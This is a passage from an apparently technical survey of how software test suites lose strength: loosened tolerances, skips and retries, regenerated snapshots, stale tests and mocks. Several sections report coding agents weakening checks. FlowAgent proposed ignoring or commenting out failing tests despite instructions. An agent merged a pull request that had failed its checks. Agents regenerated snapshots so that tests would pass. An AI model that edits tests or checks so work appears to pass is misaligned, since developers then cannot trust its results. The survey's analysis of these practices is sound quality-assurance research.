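*Automated Assertion Generation and Regression Testing for Machine Learning Notebooks* (2025) describes a tool that makes the same assumption, and acknowledges that the assumption may be false. The tool sets tolerances with Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance but gives very wide bounds. At 99% confidence, the tolerance is ten standard deviations, or 0.10 in the accuracy example, which would almost never catch the fault. If the noise is known to be normal, a tolerance of 2.6 standard deviations gives the same confidence and catches the fault about two times in three.

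*FASER* (Xia, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) examined 87 tests whose results vary between runs, from 22 machine-learning projects, and found that 23 had looser bounds than they needed. With a tighter bound, each of the 23 would have caught noticeably more artificial faults while still passing at least 99% of the time on correct code. Tightening raised their average mutation score, the share of artificial faults caught, from 36% to 52%, counting only faults that shifted the result without crashing the program.

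One of the 23 tests checked an attack designed to change a small model's answers to random inputs. The test passed if the fraction of answers left unchanged was below 0.5, although that fraction never rose above 0.24 in 100 runs. Changing a minus sign to a plus in the attack made it less effective, but the fraction stayed below 0.5, so the test still passed. Xia and colleagues proposed a bound of 0.29. When the paper came out, developers had accepted 14 of the group's 19 pull requests and rejected none. Tightening the bounds of the other 64 tests would have gained little, so needlessly loose bounds are common in these projects but far from universal.

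The best evidence on how tolerances change over time comes from GPU kernels, the small programs that do machine-learning arithmetic on graphics processors. Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, searched the full histories of 11 kernel libraries for commits that changed a test's tolerance. After correcting for errors found in a hand-checked sample, Shi estimated about 2.5 loosenings for every tightening. One test in the Liger-Kernel library now has an absolute tolerance of 10,000. The estimate covers all commits, whether people or agents wrote them, and some of the loosened bounds had surely been too strict.

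Strict tolerances can fail correct code. The defaults in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, flagged 24% of runs of correct Liger kernels. For one kernel, the smallest tolerance that every correct run satisfied was 0.00625 on ordinary inputs and 20 times larger, 0.125, on awkward ones. A single tolerance that suits the awkward inputs is far too loose for the ordinary ones. Shi tried 400 ways of tuning fixed tolerances. Of those that kept false alarms to 1% on every group of inputs, none caught more than 31 of 53 mutants (kernels with deliberately introduced bugs). A tool that calculated a separate bound for each output caught 50 of the 53 and raised no false alarms on correct kernels in the main tests.

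When a test with a loose tolerance misses a fault, the tolerance may not be the main cause. In vLLM, a program for running language models, a kernel read from the wrong place in memory and corrupted its output. Most settings of its test had a tolerance of 0.5, which the fix cut to 0.01 or less, but the test also compared only a small slice of the output. When Shi replayed the fault on more demanding inputs, the old tolerances were tight enough to catch it in 75 of 80 runs. This suggests that the test missed the fault in large part because it compared so little of the output.

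Wide tolerances become more harmful when people also replace expected values. With a fixed target of 0.80 and a tolerance of 0.05, average accuracy cannot fall much below 0.75 before the test starts failing often. But if someone resets the target to the current result after each small drop, accuracy can fall from 0.80 to 0.77, 0.74 and 0.71, and the test will hardly ever fail.

### Skips, retries and quarantine

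Instead of changing what a test accepts, a developer or agent can change what happens when it fails. In Python projects, this often takes a single line:

```python
# before
def test_small_order_pays_rate_plus_ten_percent(small_basket):
    ...

# after: skip the test
@pytest.mark.skip(reason="fails sometimes, investigate later")
def test_small_order_pays_rate_plus_ten_percent(small_basket):
    ...

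# or: accept one pass in up to three attempts
@flaky(max_runs=3, min_passes=1)
def test_small_order_pays_rate_plus_ten_percent(small_basket):
    ...
```

The main options differ in whether the test still runs and whether anyone sees the result.

| Edit | Does the test run? | What happens if it fails? |
|---|---|---|
| Skip | No | Nothing, but the report usually counts the skip |
| Expected failure | Usually | The report lists the failure, and the build stays green |
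| Quarantine | Yes, apart from the main suite | The failure does not block the change |
| Retry | Yes, several times if necessary | The build fails only if too few attempts pass |
| Exclusion through configuration | No | Nothing, and the report may not mention the test |

A skip loses every fault that only that test would have caught. An expected-failure mark can do the same after its reason has gone. Someone fixes the known fault, the test begins to pass, and the mark stays in place. If the fault returns, the report again lists an expected failure. (The pytest framework has a strict setting that fails the build when such a test unexpectedly passes, which forces someone to remove the mark.)

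Tests excluded through configuration are the hardest to notice. Chromium's *On disabling tests* explains that developers can leave a test out of the build for a particular system, and then only someone who parses the source code would know it existed. The same guidance gives sound reasons for disabling a test. The test may be impossible to run on some systems, temporarily broken by another change, or not working yet.

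Retries don't hide faults that make a test fail every time. They can hide only intermittent faults, such as two threads occasionally writing to the same data in the wrong order. If a fault makes a test fail in 30% of runs, a single run has a 30% chance of catching it. If the project accepts any pass in three attempts, all three have to fail, and the chance drops to 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%. If the project required two passes out of three, the chance would be 21.6%.

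Retrying can still be a better choice than widening a tolerance. In the accuracy example, allowing three attempts at a tolerance of 0.02 cuts false alarms from 4.6% to 0.009% and leaves a 60% chance of catching the fault. Widening the tolerance to 0.03 instead gives more false alarms (0.27%) and a lower chance of catching the fault (50%). If one commit widens the tolerance to 0.03 and another adds the retries, that chance falls to 12.5%. The retry figures assume that each attempt draws fresh random numbers, because with a fixed seed every attempt would give the same result.

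### How long disabled tests stay disabled

Many skipped tests are not re-enabled, although people usually describe a skip as temporary. *How Disabled Tests Manifest in Test Maintainability Challenges?* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2021) traced 3,017 disabled tests in 15 large open-source Java systems between 2015 and 2020. By the end of the period, developers had re-enabled 30% of them and deleted 28%, and 41% were still disabled.

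Tests that were re-enabled had been disabled for a median of 39 days, and those that were deleted for a median of 92. The tests still disabled when the study ended had been that way for a median of 793 days, and the true figure must be higher because they had not yet been re-enabled or deleted. A test disabled for two years misses two years of changes to the code, so re-enabling it may take considerable work. Kim and colleagues suggest that many of the deleted tests had become obsolete while disabled.

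The group also examined why developers had disabled a sample of about 340 tests. Developers had disabled 40% of them to hide a failure, and re-enabled only 31% of those after a fix. They re-enabled even fewer of the flaky tests, 7 of 42 (17%). They had better reasons for disabling others, such as tests that needed a password or a manually configured database.

If a project disabled ten tests a month and about 70% never returned, it would lose more than 80 tests in a year, though some of those would be obsolete. Nobody has shown that tests disabled by agents stay disabled as long as those disabled by people, and an agent could in principle go through the disabled tests every week and try to restore them.

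Marking a test as flaky may keep agents from repairing it. FlowAgent ignores failures of tests already known to be flaky, according to the October 2026 paper by Ziftci and colleagues. This is sensible because such failures often have nothing to do with the developer's change, and an irrelevant suggestion would confuse people. But the filter also excludes those tests from automatic repair. If the project also retries or quarantines its flaky tests, a real fault behind one of them is unlikely to get attention.

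FlowAgent sometimes proposes disabling tests. One rejected fix added an `@Ignore` annotation with a note to investigate later, and others commented out the failing tests, despite instructions to the contrary. Google's team is adding a step to catch such proposals before developers see them.

### One noisy night

Noisy test results create pressure to make these edits. Meiklejohn's *The Test Suite Was the Incident* describes a night in June 2026 on Zabriskie, a social app for live-music fans. Agents had written nearly all of the app and its tests. About a dozen pull requests were waiting to merge. Of 168 CI runs, 49 failed and another 10 were cancelled. Most of the trouble was unrelated to the changes under test.

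The main cause was shared test data. About half the suite used the same made-up user, `e2etester`. An agent working on a statistics feature needed that user to have attended a show, so its test added an attendance record. Another feature's test then began to fail because it expected exactly one person at its show and there were now two. Later, a change to the song database broke the shared starting data, and several unrelated pull requests failed at once. Each agent had taken a reasonable shortcut for its own task, but nobody was maintaining the shared data as a whole.

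Agents kept investigating, patching and rerunning, which used up about $180 of CI quota. The project temporarily relaxed the rules that stop failing changes from merging. An agent then merged a pull request that had failed its checks and that Meiklejohn had identified as broken, and another pull request reverted it a minute later.

Meiklejohn reports no skipped tests, and the repairs correctly gave the affected tests their own data. The case is one developer's account of one night, and it is evidence of pressure to weaken tests, not of a suite that got weaker. It would have been easier to change "exactly one attendee" to "at least one" or to skip that test, and either edit would have cleared the failure immediately. Retries would not have helped, because the failures happened every time.

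A common rule for identifying flaky tests could even have made a skip look justified. *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies of Flaky Tests* (2021) reports that when practitioners suspect a failure is flaky, they check whether the failing test runs any code that the commit changed, and treat the failure as flaky if it does not. Shared data can break a test that runs none of the changed code, so the rule would probably have mislabelled some of Zabriskie's failures as flaky. Five of the practitioners interviewed for the study recalled flaky tests that their teams had deliberately left alone.

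## Regenerated snapshots and golden files

A snapshot, or golden file, is a stored copy of a program's output, and a snapshot test passes as long as the program still produces that output. One command can replace thousands of lines of expected output in a snapshot test, while replacing an expected value by hand usually changes a single number.

### How a snapshot test works

Jest is a widely used test framework for JavaScript. A Jest test might build the web shop's delivery page and end with this line:

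```javascript
expect(deliveryPage).toMatchSnapshot();
```

The official guide, Jest's *Snapshot Testing*, describes what happens next.

1. On the first run there is nothing to compare with, so Jest writes the page's HTML to a snapshot file and the test passes.
2. The developer commits that file together with the code.
3. On later runs, Jest compares the current page with the file. If anything differs, the test fails and Jest prints the differences.
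4. If the difference is a mistake, the developer fixes the code. If it is intended, the developer runs `jest --updateSnapshot`, which stores the current output for every failing snapshot test.

A snapshot records what the program did, which may not be what it should have done. If the page showed a wrong fee on the first run, that fee became the expected result. Part of the appeal is that nobody has to work out the right answer in advance. In a survey by Fujita and colleagues, 32 of 60 practitioners named ease of implementation as a benefit.

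The update command cannot distinguish intended changes from mistakes. Jest's guide tells developers to fix any bugs first, because otherwise the command will store the buggy output. Running the command also takes very little effort for an agent instructed to make the tests pass, because it updates any number of failing snapshots without the agent having to read them.

Deleting a snapshot has the same effect. As Fujita and colleagues explain, Jest stores the current output the next time the tests run, without checking it against anything. If an agent deletes the file, reruns the tests and commits the result, the pull request looks like an ordinary update. Since version 20, Jest has not written missing snapshots on a CI server unless someone passes the update option, so the test should fail there if the snapshot was deleted and not replaced. But agents usually run the tests before they commit,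 and that run creates the replacement.

Some tools are stricter about missing files. Catch2, a C++ test framework, has a script that checks stored output. An older copy of that script, in Android's source code, prints "first approval" and returns an error if the stored file is missing.

### One wrong line among forty

Suppose the delivery page's snapshot is 300 lines long and no other test checks the fee. A developer asks an agent to rename a styling label from `cell` to `field`, which affects 40 of the lines. The agent also tidies up the fee function and types 1.01 instead of 1.10. The snapshot test fails, and the differences include these:

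```diff
-  <td class="cell">8.00</td>
+  <td class="field">8.00</td>

-  <td class="cell">6.60</td>
+  <td class="field">6.06</td>

-  <td class="cell">France</td>
+  <td class="field">France</td>
```

The rename would have changed the line with the fee anyway, so 40 lines differ with or without the fault. The agent runs the update command and the test passes. A reviewer who has read a dozen identical renames may well skip the rest.

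Months later, someone notices that the shop is undercharging and restores 1.10. The test then fails because the page shows 6.60 and the snapshot contains 6.06. A person who knows the reason for the fix will update the snapshot again, but an agent that knows only that the test is failing might put 1.01 back.

Loosening an assertion weakens a test in a different way from regenerating a snapshot. The table compares the two snapshots with a loosened assertion, which checks that the fee is greater than zero.

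| Fee on the page | Correct snapshot | Wrong snapshot | Greater than zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.60 (correct) | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| 6.06 (the accepted fault) | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 66.00 (another fault) | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The loosened assertion misses both faults but doesn't block a fix. The wrong snapshot still compares exactly, but against the wrong reference. Like any wrong expected value, it fails on a correct program, and ordinary mutation testing won't expose it. It still has some value, since any further change to the page will make it fail.

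Even a low error rate can matter when updates are frequent. An earlier study of 569 repositories by some of the same researchers found that 8.2% of commits updated snapshot files. At that rate, a project with 2,000 commits a year would make 164 such updates. If one in 20 contained a wrong line and reviewers missed half of those (both rates are invented for illustration), the project would store about four wrong results a year. Each later regeneration would keep the wrong lines as long as the program still produced them.

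### What snapshots add

Snapshot tests catch faults that other tests miss. In their October 2026 study, Fujita and colleagues started with 13,256 JavaScript repositories with more than 500 stars and found 340 that used Jest's snapshot tests. They could run the tests in 249. They measured each full suite, its snapshot tests alone, and its other tests alone. They had mutation scores for only 51 repositories.

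| Median | All tests | Snapshot tests only | Other tests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage (249 repositories) | 86.7% | 59.6% | 69.9% |
| Mutation score (51 repositories) | 36.5% | 22.2% | 28.8% |
| Mutation score, covered code only | 68.4% | 52.2% | 52.8% |

Including the snapshot tests raised the number of detected mutants by a factor of about 1.3. In the median project, 9.5% of mutants were detected only by snapshot tests. Snapshot tests and the other tests detected different individual mutants, but neither group clearly specialised in a particular kind. None of the 16 mutation operators showed a significant difference between the groups after correction for multiple comparisons.

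Some of that gain may not come from the snapshots, because the researchers counted any test with a snapshot comparison as a snapshot test, even if it also had ordinary assertions. A team without snapshots might also have written other tests in their place.

More importantly, outside mutation testing, a failing snapshot catches a fault only if someone examines the difference and rejects it. The factor of 1.3 therefore describes what snapshots can add when people review the updates properly. Snapshots would add very little in a project that regenerated them after every failure without looking at the changes.

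In the survey, 17 of the 60 practitioners said snapshot results were hard to review or interpret, and 10 said it was easy to overlook a problem or update a snapshot by accident. One wrote that large snapshots end up "ignored or updated without thought". Another 13 complained about false alarms, such as one renamed class breaking every related snapshot. But 16 listed easy checking of results as a benefit. Both views are plausible, since a three-line diff is much easier to read than a 300-line one. The survey went to 1,159 developers, so the 60 may not be typical.

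### When regeneration is the right repair

A ban on regenerating stored output would block good changes, including ones that strengthen a suite. Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues (2026), in *MULTI-SWT-BENCH*, asked agents to write tests that reproduce reported bugs. One bug was in Catch2, which did not correctly report certain unexpected exceptions as test failures. The agent wrote four tests for it, all of which failed on the faulty version and passed after the fix.

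But Catch2 also has a test that runs many other tests and compares their combined output with an approved file. The agent's tests added new exception reports to that output and raised the total number of assertions from 2,208 to 2,211, so the comparison failed and the benchmark counted the whole attempt as unsuccessful. Nothing was wrong with the new tests, but the agent should also have updated the approved file.

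The comparison script in the Android copy skips any test tagged `[approvals]`. Tagging the new tests would probably have avoided the failure, but then nobody would compare their output with anything. Updating the approved file is better if someone checks that only the expected lines changed.

Regeneration is also common in agents' work on the programming language mochi (`mochilang/mochi`). *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,262 performance fixes that agents proposed in 582 repositories up to October 2025. OpenAI's Codex adapted existing tests to new behaviour in 70 of its fixes, mostly by regenerating snapshots, and 44 of those 70 were in mochi. The high total therefore reflects one project more than a general habit of Codex.

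Qi and colleagues recorded these updates as adaptations and did not judge whether each new golden file was correct, so the study does not show that the updates were unjustified. In the one update they describe in detail, Codex made mochi's virtual machine use faster instructions specific to integers or decimals. Six golden files listed the old instructions and had to change for the improvement to go ahead, so Codex changed names such as `Add` to `AddInt`. The new versions confirm that the compiler produces the new instructions, but no test measured whether those instructions were faster.

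Golden files also miss faults that no test input triggers, as a later mochi fix shows. After the fix was merged, the compiler produced text instead of a number in one kind of database-style join. None of the tests in the pull request used an input that triggered this fault, so regeneration hadn't hidden it. Qi and colleagues found it by generating new tests for the changed lines and comparing the program's results before and after the fix.

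It is unclear how closely people read such updates. One performance fix in mochi changed 107 test files. Across all repositories, users of Codex, Cursor and Claude Code merged 306 of their own agents' fixes, 209 of them within an hour. Of those 209, 97% had no written comment from a person. Some users may have read the changes carefully and had nothing to add, but an hour is not long to review a pull request with a hundred changed files.

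### Safer ways to update

Jest's guide recommends treating snapshots as code, which means keeping them short and reviewing them like any other change. A style checker can reject snapshots above a chosen length. Jest can step through failed snapshots one at a time, or update only the snapshots of tests whose names match a pattern. For values such as dates and random identifiers, a test can check only the type, which prevents pointless failures and leaves fewer updates to review.

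When a change follows a simple rule, a script can do much of the review. In the delivery example, someone can apply the rename to the old snapshot and compare the result with the new one:

```sh
sed 's/class="cell"/class="field"/' old.snap | diff - new.snap
```

The 39 harmless differences disappear, and the only one left is the fee:

```
<   <td class="field">6.60</td>
---
>   <td class="field">6.06</td>
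```

A similar check could work for mochi. A script could turn the specialised instruction names in the new golden files back into the general ones and confirm that nothing else had changed. Someone would still have to check separately whether the compiler had picked the right instruction each time.

Important values should also have an ordinary assertion next to the snapshot. If the delivery test also required the fee to equal 6.60, the update command would rewrite the snapshot but not the assertion, and the test would keep failing. The agent would then have to edit the assertion itself, which is much easier to spot in a pull request than one line among 40. Jest's inline snapshots don't provide this protection. They are in the test file and look like ordinary expected values, but the update command rewrites them too.

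The update command can also be more restrictive. *Testing and benchmarking emerging supercomputers via the MFC flow solver* (Wilfong, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a fluid-flow simulator with over 500 test cases, each with a golden file of numerical results that later runs must match to within a tiny tolerance. If a test needs to track an additional result, a developer can run it with `--add-new-variables`, which adds the new result to the golden file and leaves the existing values unchanged. If a fault has altered one of the old results, the test will still fail on its next run, whereas a full regeneration would have stored the faulty value.

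MFC also saves a second file with each golden file, recording the build settings and hardware that produced it. This can help a reviewer tell whether a changed number might come from a different machine or compiler. When an existing value has to change for a good reason, the restricted command doesn't help, and someone still has to work out the correct value before replacing the old one.

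## Tests that stop checking the code without being edited

Loosened assertions, skips and regenerated snapshots leave an edit in the commit history that someone could find and question. A suite can also get weaker while its existing tests stay the same. The code may change so that an old test no longer checks anything useful, new code may come with weaker tests than the old code had, or a mock may keep imitating the old behavior of a service that has since changed.

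### Stale tests

jsoup is a Java library that reads HTML and can print it back with tidy line breaks and indentation. A developer changed one of its layout rules. If a link or similar element comes first in a block, with only blank space before it, jsoup now puts it on an indented line of its own. Three tests that compared the formatted output failed. Another test, `unwrap()`, kept passing because it strips the line breaks from the output before comparing it with the expected text. If the new rule broke tomorrow, `unwrap()` would still pass. The developer rewrote it to compare the formatted output directly.

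A stale test is one that still passes but no longer meaningfully checks the behaviour it is there to check. Strictly speaking, `unwrap()` had ignored line breaks all along, so it lost nothing. The requirements grew and the test stayed the same. But a stale test can also stop catching a fault that it used to catch. Suppose the web shop has a test for an order of exactly 50 euros, the smallest that qualifies for free delivery:

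```python
def test_order_of_exactly_50_goes_free():
    basket = Basket(country="FR", prices=[50.00])
    courier = Mock()
    courier.rate.return_value = 6.00
    assert delivery_fee(basket, courier) == 0
```

This test catches the slip from `>=` to `>`, which would charge that customer 6.60. Then the shop lowers the threshold to 40 euros.

| Threshold | Fee for a 50-euro order with `>=` | Fee with `>` | Does the test catch the slip? |
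|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 6.60 | Yes |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | No |

The test passes before and after the change and runs the same lines, so neither the CI result nor line coverage reveals the problem. A bug could now charge customers who spend exactly 40 euros for delivery, and the suite would still pass.

### How well agents find them

The jsoup commit is one of 314 tasks in TEBench, a benchmark that Shang, Zhang and colleagues built from the histories of 10 Java projects (*Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, 2026). Each task comes from a commit in which a developer changed code and tests together. The researchers kept the new code, restored the old tests, and asked an agent to find and fix whatever was out of date. They then compared the agent's choice of tests with the developer's. A test counted as stale if it still passed on the new code but the developer had updated it.

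They tried seven configurations, which combined three agent programs (Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode) with six models. The score for finding the right tests is F1, which combines precision (how many of the agent's choices were right) with recall (how many of the right tests it found):

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Overall, the seven configurations scored between 45.7% and 49.4%. The type of test made far more difference than the choice of agent or model.

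| What the change required | Tasks that included it | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing a test that now fails | 172 | 59.9% |
| Adding a test for new behaviour | 199 | 52.9% |
| Updating a stale test | 207 | 35.8% |

Two thirds of the benchmark's tasks included a stale test. The share is probably lower among ordinary commits, because the benchmark contains only commits whose test changes affected the results or the coverage.

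Codex CLI's work on the jsoup task helps explain the low score for stale tests. Codex read the code change, searched for related tests and ran one test file, where one test failed. It fixed that test and added a new one. When it ran the whole suite, two more tests failed in another package, so it fixed those too. Everything then passed, coverage of the changed code was adequate, and Codex stopped. Working from one failure to the next gives an agent no reason to revisit a passing test, and Codex never touched `unwrap()`. Neither did Claude Code or OpenCode.

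The agents found 42% of stale tests on average, presumably by reading the change and looking for related tests, so Shang and colleagues go too far in concluding that this way of working cannot deal with them. Some of those finds may have been lucky, because the agents changed about 3.6 test methods in tasks where the developer had changed only one.

Repairing a stale test seems to be much easier than finding it. The agents' edits scored 78% in tasks with only stale tests and 84% in tasks with only failing tests, on a measure that combines whether the tests run with how closely they match the developer's version. A simple script that listed every test calling the changed code found 59% of the stale tests, more than any agent did, but it also raised over 39,000 false alarms across the benchmark. An agent could start from such a list and read through the candidates, although nobody has tested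 whether this works.

The benchmark may score agents too low, since it treats the developer's choice as the only right answer. But Shang and colleagues also made the task easier by telling the agents that tests might be out of date and that passing was not enough, a warning agents may not get with ordinary tasks. The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better. A stale test usually needs modifying, and Milanese and colleagues confirmed that in real projects agents modify tests less often than people do.

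### Dilution

A suite's overall strength can also fall because new code has weaker tests than old code, even if every old test works as well as ever. Say that a suite kills 800 of 1,000 mutants, a score of 80%. New features then add 500 mutants, and their tests kill 250 of them:

```
before:  800 / 1,000                  = 80%
after:  (800 + 250) / (1,000 + 500)   = 70%
```

The suite catches every mutant it caught before and 250 more, so by one standard it has improved. But the program can now go wrong in more ways. If a fault is equally likely to resemble any of the mutants, the chance that the suite misses it has risen from 20% to 30%. If half of all new faults occur in the new code, which holds only a third of the mutants, the chance is 35%.

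If the project keeps adding code of the same kind, the score falls towards 50%, but it does so more and more slowly:

| Batches of new code | Killed | All mutants | Score | Surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 1,000 | 80% | 200 |
| 1 | 1,050 | 1,500 | 70% | 450 |
| 2 | 1,300 | 2,000 | 65% | 700 |
| 4 | 1,800 | 3,000 | 60% | 1,200 |
| 10 | 3,300 | 6,000 | 55% | 2,700 |

Each batch adds another 250 surviving mutants, but the first batch lowers the score by 10 points and the last six together lower it by only 5. Someone who watched only the score might think the problem was nearly over.

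Fixing dilution requires better tests for the new code. The old tests are fine, so there is nothing to restore, as there would be after a weakening edit. Either problem can lower the mutation score, but rerunning the old mutants separately shows which one occurred.

### Do tests reach the code that agents add?

*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests from five coding agents, 532 in Java and 4,350 in Python. Of those that changed the program itself, 50.4% changed no tests. This would matter little if existing tests already ran the changed lines, so the researchers measured coverage on the merged pull requests in projects they could build, which left 213 in Java and 1,664 in Python.

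Existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed executable lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python requests, they ran none of those lines.

In 64 Java requests and 605 Python requests, the agent changed both code and tests. For these, Dipongkor and colleagues ran the suite with and without the agent's test changes to see what those changes added.

| Requests with code and tests | Java | Python |
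|---|---|---|
| Average coverage of the changed lines without the agent's test changes | 70.5% | 24.8% |
| Average coverage with them | 86.1% | 34.5% |
| Requests in which coverage rose | 35.9% | 22.5% |

The Java figure of 35.9% is better than it looks. The paper reports that existing tests already ran every changed line in 42.2% of requests, so coverage could not rise in those. If that is 27 of the 64 requests, as the percentage suggests, coverage rose in 23 of the other 37.

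This doesn't explain the Python results, because existing tests there rarely covered the whole change. Among the Python pull requests without a coverage gain, 74.8% did add new tests, but those tests ran none of the changed lines that the old tests had missed. They may have strengthened the suite elsewhere, but they did little to test the new code.

Error handling had the worst coverage. In blocks that catch errors, 81% of the new Python lines and 86% of the new Java lines were not run by any test, though the Java figure is based on only 43 lines. In the web shop, this code would decide what to charge when the courier's price service is down.

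Low coverage also limits the mutation score. If mutants are spread evenly over the lines, a suite with the average coverage of 34.5% can kill at most about a third of the mutants in that new Python code. A project whose older code has an 80% mutation score would see its overall score fall quickly as it added such code.

The study did not measure how well tests covered the projects' older code, so it can't show how many suites were diluted. It also had no human comparison group. Milanese and colleagues compared agents with humans in Java, and in the 95 repositories they could build, they detected no difference in how well tests covered the production changes. Human teams may dilute their suites just as much per change, but agents can make many more changes.

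### When a mock no longer matches the real thing

The small-basket test uses a mock courier that always returns 6.00. Python's ordinary `Mock` object accepts calls to any method, with any arguments. Suppose an agent renames the real courier's `rate` method to `quote` but doesn't update the delivery function. The function now crashes on every real order below the free-delivery threshold, but the test still passes because the mock still accepts calls to `rate`. The documentation for Python's *unittest.mock* describes this as a general flaw of mocking and recommends integration tests, which run the real parts together.

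It also describes a partial remedy called autospeccing. The test can build its mock from the real class:

```python
courier = create_autospec(Courier, instance=True)
courier.rate.return_value = 6.00
```

This mock has only the real class's methods, and they accept only the same arguments. After the rename, the second line raises an error and the test fails. But someone still types in the 6.00 by hand, so the mock can return a value that the real method would not.

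| Change to the real courier | Test with plain mock | Test with autospecced mock | Test with the real courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rate` becomes `quote` | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| `rate` also requires the parcel's weight | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| `rate` returns cents instead of euros | Passes | Passes | Fails |

*When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) describes a university exam-grading application for which a coding assistant wrote all the code under one developer's direction. Four features passed the full test suite and then failed in use. One generated text with a language model and silently produced nothing when the model's answer hit a length limit. The tests had missed this because they used a mock model that never reached that limit. Another feature overwrote existing data when the model returned an empty answer. In the third,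 the browser blocked a document preview, and in the fourth, an image was too large for the real service.

The mocks in these cases had probably never matched real behavior, so the cases show that mocks can hide faults, but not that the suite became weaker. The most serious fault did not involve mocks. A wrong assumption about question identifiers made edits to one exam appear in another, and several hundred tests passed despite the fault.

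### Do agents use more mocks?

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, searched 1.25 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories. They looked for test changes that added a name containing a word such as "mock", "stub" or "fake". Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added at least one mock, compared with 26% of the others.

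Some of that difference may be due to agents being more active in projects that use many mocks anyway. Hora and Robbes therefore compared agents with other committers in the same repositories. In 179 repositories with at least 50 agent commits, the median share was 36% for agents and 28% for the others. In 282 repositories with 10 to 49 agent commits, the medians were 27% for agents and 24% for the others, a difference they call negligible.

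So agents seem to add mocks somewhat more often, at least where they do a lot of the work. Part of the gap may come from commit size, which the study did not adjust for. Agents' commits tend to be large, and a large commit is more likely to include at least one mock. The study also did not check whether the new mocks had replaced real objects or belonged to new tests. Replacing a real database with a mock usually removes some checking, while a new test with a mock may catch faults that no test caught before.

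Written instructions might help limit agents' use of mocks, though the evidence here is weak because it comes from only two projects. The `CLAUDE.md` file of one project, browser-use, has an instruction never to mock anything except the language model. Hora and Robbes found only five agent commits there that added mocks, and three of those were for the language model. The file for Home Assistant, a home-automation project, has an instruction to mock external services, and 61 of the agents' 87 test commits there added a mock.

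### Why counting mocks is not enough

Mocks can make a suite stronger by letting tests check results that the code doesn't return. If a shop's code emails a receipt, for instance, a mock mail service can record the call, and the test can check the address and the amount without sending anything. This kind of check is called a mock assertion.

*Understanding and Characterizing Mock Assertions in Unit Tests* (Zhu, Terragni and colleagues, 2025) measured what such checks contribute, using 240 tests from popular Java projects that contained both mock assertions and ordinary ones. The study ran each test with only one kind of assertion at a time. Mock assertions caught 1,557 artificial faults, not counting those that crashed the program. The ordinary assertions in the same tests missed 782 of these, about half. In one example from Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data, the fault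 sent users the wrong reason for a failed login. The message went straight out over the network, so only the mock could record it.

A project that deleted its mocks to lower the count would lose checks like these. The count also doesn't show whether a mock still matches the real service, or whether another test uses the real service.

The usual advice is to mock at the edges of a program. 8th Light (2014), a software consultancy, recommends mocks for databases, web servers and external services, but advises against them between the program's internal parts. Tests with mocks at the edges run faster, don't fail when an outside service is down, and can easily simulate failures that are hard to arrange with a real service, such as a courier timing out. The tests in agents' pull requests are weakest on error handling, so some projects may need more mocks of this kind.

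But the edges are also where the exam-grading application's mocks failed, so something else has to check the real connection. Yu (2018), in *Testing on the Toilet*, gives an example from Google of a test that uploads a file to a mock storage service. The test gives the file type as `plain/text`, which the mock accepts but the real service might reject. Yu's improved version uploads the file, retrieves it and compares the contents. It can use a real server running on the same machine, or a fake, which is a simplified but working version of the service. The service's team should usually maintain the fake, since otherwise it can become outdated, as a mock can.

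If neither is available, Yu accepts that mocks may be the only option, provided that end-to-end tests or manual checks exercise the real service. The web shop could keep its fast tests with the mock courier and add a nightly test that asks the real courier for a quote to France and checks that the answer is between 3 and 15 euros. That range is far too wide to test the delivery fee, but the test would fail the same night if the courier returned 600 cents instead of 6 euros.

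## Why each change can look justified while the suite weakens

Some edits weaken a test for a good reason, and some that look like cheating are ordinary maintenance. Because a justified edit can still weaken the suite, the suite can lose much of its strength over a few hundred commits even if every author could defend every change.

### Four edits to a failing test

In each case below, a test fails and someone edits the test until it passes.

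| Why the test fails | The edit | Does the suite catch fewer faults afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| The shop has cut its surcharge from 10% to 5% | Changes the expected fee from 6.60 to 6.30 | No |
| The test insists on an order that nobody requires | Swaps two items in the expected list | No |
| A bug has put the list in the wrong order | Swaps two items in the expected list | Yes |
| New hardware gives noisier results | Widens the tolerance from 0.02 to 0.045 | Yes |

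The surcharge edit is routine maintenance, because the old test checks a rule that no longer exists. People who build benchmarks from project histories also allow for this. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) normally requires each later version of a program to pass all earlier tests, but retires a test once the developers have deliberately redefined the behaviour it checks.

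The two edits to the list concern a function that returns the shop's delivery options. Someone rewrites the function, the test fails, and the repair looks like this:

```diff
-    assert delivery_options(basket) == ["Post", "Express"]
+    assert delivery_options(basket) == ["Express", "Post"]
```

If the shop doesn't care about the order, the old test was too strict, and the new one catches the same faults as before, such as a missing option. A test that ignored the order would be better, since the next harmless reshuffle will break the new one too. But if the shop wants the cheapest option first and the rewrite broke the sorting, the new test requires the wrong order and will fail when someone fixes the sorting. The test diff is the same in both cases, and the change to the function may be too, so reading the code and tests more carefully won't show which case it is.

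The evidence has to come from outside the code and tests, and *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests how often written requirements would supply it. In this benchmark, ten coding agents each built 73 features in two to ten stages, extending their own earlier code, and hidden tests checked each stage. Sometimes an agent's own tests covered every acceptance criterion and passed, but the hidden tests failed. In a sample of 60 such cases, a specification stated the correct result outright in 34, and the result followed from the specifications in another 12. In the other 14, the correct result depended on the existing code.

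The specifications were enough in about three quarters of the sample, but the benchmark supplies a detailed specification for every stage. Egashira and colleagues found that ordinary projects rarely have anything similar.

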